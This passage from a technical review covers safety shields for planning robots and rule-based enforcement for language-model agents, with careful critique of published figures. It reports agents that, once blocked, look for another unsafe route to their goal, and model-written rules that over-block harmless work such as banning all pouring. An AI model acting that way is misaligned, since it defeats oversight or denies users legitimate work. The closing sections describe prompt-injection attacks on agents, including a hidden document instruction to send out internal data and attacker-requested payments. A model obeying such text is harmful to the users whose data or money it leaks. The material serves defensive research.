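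The new shield tests an action using a shield designed for a robot that can observe the true state. For each belief in the envelope, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which that shield would allow the action. The new shield allows the action only if every sum is at least a threshold β. In the example, an action that is safe only in state 1 passes at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6, although the midpoint belief alone would pass at both.

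The table shows how more data helps in the aisle example. It assumes that the observed rates are exactly 70% and 20% and that the robot starts from even odds. Each interval has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. The last column gives the number of consecutive "no obstacle" reports the robot needs before its lowest possible belief that the aisle is clear reaches 90%.

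| Labelled readings in each kind of aisle | "No obstacle" if clear | "No obstacle" if cluttered | Lowest belief after two reports | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35–93% | 3–56% | 0.28 | no number is enough |
| 100 | 60–79% | 13–29% | 0.81 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 67–73% | 18–23% | 0.898 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 69–71% | 19–21% | 0.92 | 2 |

With ten readings, the intervals overlap, so a "no obstacle" report might even be evidence of clutter. Beyond ten readings, a hundred times as much data makes the intervals about ten times narrower. The robot needs 10,000 readings to drive fast as early as it would if it trusted the estimates.

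### Two probabilities in one guarantee

Scarbro and Mangal prove that

P_data[ P(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ 1 − α

The outer probability is over the datasets that the engineer might have collected. For α = 0.05, at least 95% of them give intervals that all contain the true rates. The engineer has only one dataset and cannot tell whether it is among the rest.

The inner probability is over the robot's runs, and its bound holds if the intervals are right. At each step, there is a probability of at least β that the perfect-information shield would allow the chosen action. An allowed action keeps the robot in a chosen set of safe states with probability at least γ (not the discount factor here). If the run starts in the safe set, multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives the bound.

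The bound falls quickly as runs get longer. In TaxiNet, γ is 1 and a run lasts 20 steps, so thresholds of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 guarantee safety in only 4%, 12% and 36% of runs. In the observed runs, 57%, 75% and 66% had no failure. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would need a threshold of about 0.997. Scarbro and Mangal tested no threshold above 0.95. At 0.95, 27% of runs already reached a point where the shield permitted no action.

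Their simulation ends a run at that point and records it as "stuck". The theorem assumes that the robot always takes a permitted action, so it doesn't cover what a real aircraft would do next. The Verona shields have a default action for this situation, but someone would have to show that it is safe.

### Fewer failures, more stuck runs

Besides TaxiNet, Scarbro and Mangal tested a grid with obstacles, a pole balanced on a cart (CartPole), and a grid on which the robot can run out of fuel. They compared the envelope with four other shields:

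- a cheaper version that tracks 500 sampled beliefs instead of bounds;
- a single belief computed from the estimated rates;
- a belief based only on the latest sensor output;
- the shield of Carr and colleagues, which considers which states are possible but not how probable they are.

Each cell below gives the percentage of 200 runs that failed, followed by the percentage that got stuck. The remaining runs finished safely. A dash means the computation was too slow or too large.

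| Task | States / outputs | Envelope | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Latest output | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16 / 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacles | 50 / 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
| CartPole | 82 / 82 | – | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuelling | 344 / 29 | – | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | – |

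For each shield with a threshold, the table shows results at the threshold that produced the fewest failures. Scarbro and Mangal chose these thresholds using the same runs reported in the table, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

The envelope failed less often than the single belief on both tasks where it could run, but it got stuck more often. In the obstacle grid, where 50 states produce just three outputs, only 14% of the envelope's runs finished safely. When Scarbro and Mangal instead chose the thresholds that gave the most safe runs, the single belief had more safe runs than the envelope, with 63% against 53% on TaxiNet and 42% against 31% on the obstacle grid. With thresholds chosen this way, the shield based on the latest output finished 97% of runs safely on the refuelling task. The controller may rarely have needed a shield on that task, but the published tables have no unshielded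 runs for comparison.

Scarbro and Mangal also searched for the most harmful error rates within the intervals. On TaxiNet, these raised the envelope's failure rate only to 27%, but raised its share of stuck runs to 34.5%. In another TaxiNet test with harmful rates, they varied α, which changes the width of the intervals, from 0.01 to 0.30. Varying α affected the results less than the choice of β did. At β = 0.9, the envelope's lowest failure rate was 27%, with 53.5% of runs finishing safely. The single belief failed in 29.5% of runs and finished 70% safely, so the envelope prevented few failures while keeping many runs from finishing.

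They also compared the envelope with a conformal shield, which acts on a set of states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. On simulated camera data, the conformal shield at its most cautious setting failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, while the envelope failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%.

The envelope is also slow. A TaxiNet decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 9 microseconds for the single belief, and the envelope could not handle CartPole's 82 states. Part of the envelope's caution comes from its simplified bounds. On TaxiNet, its worst-case probability that an action was safe averaged about 0.05 below the lowest probability found by sampling beliefs.

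None of these tests could measure how often the intervals fail to contain the true error rates, because the simulator always drew those rates from inside the intervals. Only TaxiNet and CartPole used a learned perception system. For the two grids, Scarbro and Mangal wrote the error rates by hand and added a margin.

### Robust shielding against a set of possible models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) address the reverse problem, in which the agent observes the true state but nobody knows the probabilities with which its actions change it. They assume access to a simulator that can sample every action in every state, and use the samples to put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each transition probability. The result is a robust MDP, in which an imagined opponent picks the worst probabilities within the intervals at every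 step.

Samples alone can't rule out a move that has never occurred, so the method also needs either a list of the possible moves or the lowest probability that a possible move can have.

The shield gives the agent a "violation budget", which starts at the permitted risk for the whole run. With each action, the agent also sets a budget for each possible next state. The average of these budgets, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, must not exceed the current budget. No state may get a budget lower than the risk that remains there even with the safest actions.

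This avoids the problem of the two corridors, where a shield in one corridor could not observe what the planner would have done in the other. With a limit of 0.5, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right before it enters either. It may then crash on the left but not on the right. However, the agent has to plan its risks in advance, which an ordinary planner such as POMCP does not do.

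Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield allows stays within the limit throughout a run of any length. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the shield still allows a policy that earns nearly as much reward as any policy that is safe under all the possible models, and that the gap shrinks as the data improve.

The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and PacMan, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. A shield based on estimates alone often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit at small and moderate sample sizes. The robust shields stayed within the limit, and their rewards rose towards those of a shield with the exact model.

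The amount of data is large for such small problems. The bomb grid has 225 states and five actions, so 20,000 samples for each state-action pair make 22.5 million simulated moves. The safety tests were small, with 15 episodes for each of three random seeds. Ordinary PacMan had a risk limit of 5%, and even 45 episodes without a violation would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 6.4%, which is above that limit. The evidence for safety is therefore mainly the proof. Four of the six tasks required only a 50% probability of safety.

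### Data that do not resemble deployment

The intervals of Scarbro and Mangal stay valid when a shield changes the robot's behaviour, whereas rules fitted to traces may not. This is because the shield changes which states the robot visits, but not how often the sensor errs in a given state.

The intervals don't stay valid when the sensor or its surroundings change. If dust raises the rate of false "no obstacle" reports in a cluttered aisle to 50%, only one of the four intervals in the table contains the new rate. That interval comes from ten readings and is too wide to be useful. More readings from a clean sensor make the interval narrower, but no more relevant to a dusty sensor.

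Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a check for such changes. They collect labelled data in the new environment, use them to work out which error rates are plausible, and compute the probability that the rates still lie within the old intervals. In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. In the original environment, every run succeeded and the computed probability was 0.65 to 0.78. After the team added a large bias to the estimates, at most 50.5% of runs succeeded and the probability was zero.

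The team left out smaller biases because it could not tell whether those environments still matched the model, although an engineer would need the check most in those cases. The reported confidence is also a median over states, so it can be high even when the intervals are wrong in almost half of them.

A mismatch can occur even if the environment stays the same, because one "state" in the model often covers a range of real situations. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, simulate a car that brakes when it detects an obstacle. Their formula gives a detection chance of 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40. If the model treats all distances from 30 to 40 metres as one state, data spread evenly over that range give an interval around 50%. With enough data, the interval becomes so narrow that it excludes both 62% and 38%.

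To correct this, they widen each interval by the amount that a fitted curve changes within the state. Without the widening, the computed range for the car's safety missed the true value unless the states were very small. But smaller states each have fewer readings, which widens the intervals again. Scarbro and Mangal divide each of CartPole's four measurements into just three parts, and their guarantee covers only the simplified model.

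### Errors with a common cause

The interval POMDP assumes that each sensor output depends only on the current state. This assumption fails if every later report in an aisle copies the first, for example because shiny wrapping on a box causes the same error each time. The rates for a single report are still 70% and 20%, so labelled readings from many different aisles would give the same intervals as before. But a second "no obstacle" report adds no information, so the correct belief after two reports is 0.78, while the robot's is 0.92.

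Several works on automated driving describe errors that persist over time. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), a system that overestimates a distance at one moment is likely to do so at the next. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and makes a dangerous left turn. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), once a car detected the vehicle ahead more than about 75% of the time, detecting it more often did not affect the car's success. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more.

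An engineer could add the common cause to the model as part of the state, for example "shiny wrapping present", but would have to know about the cause and label it. Dependence between readings also makes the intervals too narrow if the labelled readings come from only a few drives.

### Wrong dynamics and wrong requirements

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the dynamics are exact, and their bound is sensitive to small errors in the dynamics. If an allowed action in TaxiNet kept the aircraft safe with probability 0.99 instead of 1, the guarantee at β = 0.95 would fall from 36% to 29%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow for uncertain dynamics, but only for an agent that observes its true state. Neither method covers a robot that is uncertain about both its dynamics and its state.

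More data cannot correct a badly chosen requirement. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test two requirements on the bomb grid. Under the first, the agent must avoid every bomb with probability at least 50%. Under the second, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more, with probability at least 99%. The second looks stricter because of the higher probability, but an agent could meet it while stepping on bombs in every run.

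### What a fitted rule would need

The Verona group's fitted rules come with no comparable guarantee. Their trace shows how the planner behaves, while the sensor and collision probabilities come from a simulator and count as known. For the speed-control robot, a similar guarantee would require four additions:

1. Collect labelled sensor readings and collision counts for clear, lightly obstructed and heavily obstructed segments, and put an interval around each rate.
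2. Replace the particles with bounds on p₀, p₁ and p₂ that contain every belief the sensor intervals allow.
3. Before each move, compute the highest collision risk that these bounds and the collision intervals allow.
4. Apply the running-total limit to these highest risks, with no tolerance.

If all the intervals are right and the other assumptions hold, no move's true risk exceeds its computed risk. With a limit of 5%, the robot would then finish at least 95% of its runs without a collision. A solver could still fit another threshold to the planner's trace, but the guarantee would not depend on it.

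Slow driving would become a problem, however, because the published model gives it a collision risk of zero, which no number of collision-free stretches can prove. After 1,000 slow stretches without a collision, the 95% upper bound on the risk is 0.3% per stretch, or about 10% over a run of 35. That is above the robot's 5% limit, even if it always drives slowly. Staying within the limit would take about 2,100 collision-free stretches for each kind of segment, and more once all the intervals have to share the 5% chance of error.

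## Written rules for language-model agents, and security against attackers

Every shield described so far tests a belief or a set of possible states, but an agent built on a language model provides neither. It receives an instruction such as "transfer $100 to Bob", plans in text, calls a software tool, reads the result and plans again. The model may write that it is fairly sure which Bob the user means, but the program stores no probability that a rule could test. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security for such agents, describes them as POMDPs with an internal belief, which helps in analysing them but doesn't give an engineer a number to look up while the agent is running.

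Rules for these agents therefore usually apply to what the agent is about to do.

### Trigger, condition and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Their rule for the transfer to Bob has three parts:

- trigger: the agent is about to transfer money;
- check: the recipient is not a verified family member;
- enforce: ask the user to inspect the transfer.

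A rule can have several conditions and takes effect only if all of them hold. Besides asking the user, it can stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or report the violated rule to the model so that the model can plan again.

AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a common framework for building agents. It can check rules before an action, after the agent receives the result, and when the agent finishes its task. The check before an action matters most for safety, because the program has the action and its details but has not yet carried it out. This makes AgentSpec a post-posed shield, like the one for the traffic lights. As in the Verona shields, an action that no rule covers goes ahead. Evaluating the conditions takes 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents in the tests took 10 to 25 seconds per task.

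The rules are at least as easy to read as a threshold on a belief, but each condition is the name of a short Python function. For example, one rule stops a household robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of objects that may get wet, so someone checking the rule also has to check the list.

### What hand-written rules caught

Wang and colleagues first wrote the rules themselves. For an agent that writes and runs code, they used a benchmark with 25 kinds of risk and 30 dangerous instructions for each. They report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions, but their counts by category add up to 333 flagged programs out of the 422 the agent tried to run, or 79%. The higher figure is right only if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw, which gives 333 out of 364, or 91%. When the team inspected the flagged programs,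 it judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

Without AgentSpec, the household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With AgentSpec, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented every violation in eight driving scenarios. However, the driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written code and contains no language model, so this result provides little evidence about language-model agents.

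The team wrote its rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks, so the tests mainly show that the rules catch dangers the team already had in mind. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-written AgentSpec rules on tasks from the same household benchmark. Those rules raised no false alarms, but they caught only 17 of 52 unsafe runs (33%), far fewer than an engineer would have expected from the first result. Ma and colleagues used a newer model as the agent, and they also counted a run as unsafe if, for example, the robot carried liquids near electronics.

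### Rules written by a model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, to write them. They gave it a description of the agent, three example rules and, for the code and household agents, a tenth of the dangerous cases. They then tested the rules on the remaining cases.

Recall is the share of dangerous actions that the rules catch, and precision is the share of alarms that are justified. For the household robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean that the rules missed about 29% of the dangerous actions.

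The labels for precision and recall are almost certainly swapped. Wang and colleagues describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases in which the rules stepped in, which is recall. The test had 225 risky cases, and 215 out of 225 is 95.56%, while no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%. If the rules also stopped 88 safe tasks, their precision would be 215 out of 303, or 70.96%. The rules written by o1 therefore seem to have caught nearly all the risky cases, but about three in ten of their interventions seem to have been mistakes.

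In one such mistake, the model turned a vague instruction not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Other rules were too narrow, including one that failed to flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. For the code agent, the rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases and missed some of the others because a rule protected only the files named in the examples. In the driving tests, where o1 had no example cases, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. One rule applied the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

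The problem persisted with a newer model. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) compared rules written by people with rules written by GPT-5 on three kinds of agent. The table shows the recall of each set of rules. The figures for people's rules come from adding up the published counts.

| Agent | Rules written by people | Rules written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 95.6% | 84.6% |
| Household robot | 100% | 96.0% |
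| Web browser | 93.6% | 88.6% |

These rules are in plain language, and the agent itself judges after each action whether something has gone wrong. The figures therefore measure how often the agent noticed harm, not how often a rule prevented it. GPT-5 made the same two kinds of mistake as o1. Some rules were too narrow, such as one about putting a metal fork in the microwave, which did not cover other hazardous objects. Others were too vague, such as "microwave may cause a fire hazard", which did not identify a dangerous action.

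A program can find some bad rules before anyone uses them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn the written policies of an airline and a shop into rules for customer-service agents. Of the candidate rules, 37% for the airline and 13% for the shop could not have worked as written. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which blocked the tools that authenticate customers. Simple automatic checks repaired or removed such rules. With the remaining rules in place, the share of changes to bookings and other records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop agent.

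Other projects use more formal tools. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a model writes rules in Cedar, a readable policy language, and a program checks them for contradictions. The rule language of *Tether* (2026) is part of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. But consistent rules can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that its own rules always give the same answer in the same situation but may lack a necessary exception.

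### Revising rules from labelled runs

Ma and colleagues offer the closest comparison to AgentSpec from 2026. Their system, AutoSpec, starts from expert-written AgentSpec rules and improves them using runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe:

1. Apply the current rules to the labelled runs and collect the mistakes, both missed dangers and false alarms.
2. Use ILASP, the program that learned rock-sampling rules from POMCP traces, to find conditions that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms.
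3. Generate possible changes, such as adding a condition, an exception or a new rule.
4. Keep the change that improves the rules most, and repeat until nothing helps or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

For example, a rule against destructive file operations might gain an exception for temporary files. The expert still supplies the vocabulary, here 16 to 24 conditions for each kind of agent.

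The data consisted of 191 code runs and 100 household runs. In the most useful test, the system revised its rules using 70% of the runs, and Ma and colleagues tested them on the other 30%. For code, recall was 91.7% and precision was 100%. For the household robot, recall was 88.9% and precision was 80.0%. Ma and colleagues also report a household recall of 94.2%, but it was calculated from all 52 unsafe runs in the data, so it must include runs the system learned from.

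The revised household rules are clearly much better than the originals, which caught a third of the unsafe runs, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the test was small. The percentages are consistent with two misses among 24 unsafe code runs and two among 18 unsafe household runs. The 95% upper bounds on the share of unsafe runs missed are therefore about 24% for code and 31% for household tasks. The code rules may not keep their perfect precision in ordinary use, because a model generated the safe programs and had been instructed to avoid triggering the security conditions.

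Ten practitioners also rated both the rules and a language model that classified runs directly. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the rules 4.97 for interpretability and 4.80 for trust, and the classifier 3.45 and 2.77. But they saw the correct answer for each run before rating the explanations, so the study did not test whether they could find a faulty rule, which people did badly in the capture-the-flag experiment.

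### Learning a probability to test

A shield can also use probabilities. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It counts how often each combination of facts follows another in recorded runs. The resulting model gives the probability that the current run will stay safe from now on, and a rule can require this probability to be at least 90%. The model predicts what the agent will do, whereas a POMDP belief describes what the agent considers likely.

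In household tasks, stopping the robot whenever the probability fell below 90% cut unsafe runs from 40.6% to 2.6%, but also cut completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the model and letting it plan again instead resulted in 14.1% of runs being unsafe and 47.7% of tasks being completed.

ProbGuard learned each model from only 30 runs, although the paper calculates that a guarantee would take at least 185. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would not cover a poor choice of the facts used to describe a situation. If those facts leave out whether a pan is on the stove, for example, the model treats a kitchen with a pan on the stove and one without as the same situation.

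### Faults are not attacks

None of the POMCP studies tested security against attackers. Mazzi and colleagues made their planner err by giving it a badly chosen constant, but they did not alter its observations. An attacker can alter them.

Suppose that, in the tiger problem, the tiger is behind the left door and an attacker makes the agent hear two roars from the right. The agent's belief that the treasure is on the left rises to 0.970. The fitted rule allows the agent to open a door at 0.966 or above, so the shield permits the left door. At this belief, the shield also blocks listening and opening the right door, so the agent has to open the door with the tiger, even though the planner has made no mistake and the shield has worked as designed.

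A stricter threshold helps against faults but not against this attacker. Without an attacker, two agreeing roars point to the wrong door 3% of the time, and three do so only 0.5% of the time, because random errors tend to cancel out. An attacker who can supply two false roars can also supply a third that points the same way. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (2025) studies such an adversary, which selects false observations to lead a robot to a decoy.

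A limit on what the attacker can change would help. If an engineer knew that at most one roar could be false, the shield could require four more roars from one side than from the other. Correcting a false roar would still leave a difference of two, which is all the original rule requires. But the engineer would need a good reason to believe that the limit holds.

This deception would not work on a shield that checks only which states are possible, but, as before, such a shield would never let the agent open a door.

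### What rules on actions can still enforce

The transfer rule does not depend on why the agent wants to send the money. If a misleading message has persuaded the model to pay a stranger, the rule still triggers a question to the user, because the recipient is not a verified family member. Rules for language-model agents can therefore work even when the agent's reasoning is completely wrong, which gives them an advantage over rules on beliefs.

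*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. In one example, an agent has to summarise a supplier's document that contains a hidden instruction to send out internal data. The paper's system, FORGE, blocks a message if it goes to someone outside the organisation, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may contain sensitive information. To check the last two conditions, FORGE records which earlier messages and tool results could have affected each action. It does not have to recognise the hidden instruction or work out whether the model followed it.

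FORGE and NOMOS, the system built by Yu and colleagues, both reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. The FORGE results cover several kinds of task, but the NOMOS results cover only banking.

| System | Successful attacks, without rules | With rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
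| FORGE | 14.1% | 0.9% | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 46.5% | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but they also stopped some legitimate work. FORGE treats everything in the model's history as a possible influence on the next action, so it can block a harmless message because the agent had earlier read an untrusted document.

Blocking an action also doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task safely. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which enforcement stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. One reason was that blocked agents often looked for another unsafe way to reach their goal. Results vary by system, however. When FORGE blocked an action in customer-service tests, it gave the agent the reason, and the average success rate on airline tasks rose from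 74.7% to 81.5%.

Palumbo and colleagues prove that the agent obeys the policy if every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts the monitor uses are true. The second condition brings back the problem of honest observations in a milder form. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements, so a misled model cannot satisfy a rule by writing that the user has agreed. But if a tool returns false information, the rule will rely on it. Similarly, the transfer rule protects the user only if the list of verified family members is correct.

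Some enforcement still depends on the model's judgement. AgentSpec can ask the model to examine its own plan, and the system built by Xiao and colleagues relies on the agent to decide whether an incident has occurred. If an attacker has misled the model, its answer may be wrong for the same reason as its plan. A fixed list of permitted recipients avoids this problem because it can be checked without the model's judgement.

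Finally, an agent can obey a rule and still do harm. The banking rule in the tests by Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to people whom the user had named or had paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack runs the agent made a payment that the attacker had requested, to someone the user had paid before. A stricter rule, allowing payments only to people named in the current request, would prevent at least some of these payments. It would also block the payment when a user asks the agent to pay a bill "like last month" without naming the company. Even the existing rule blocked payment of one legitimate bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill.
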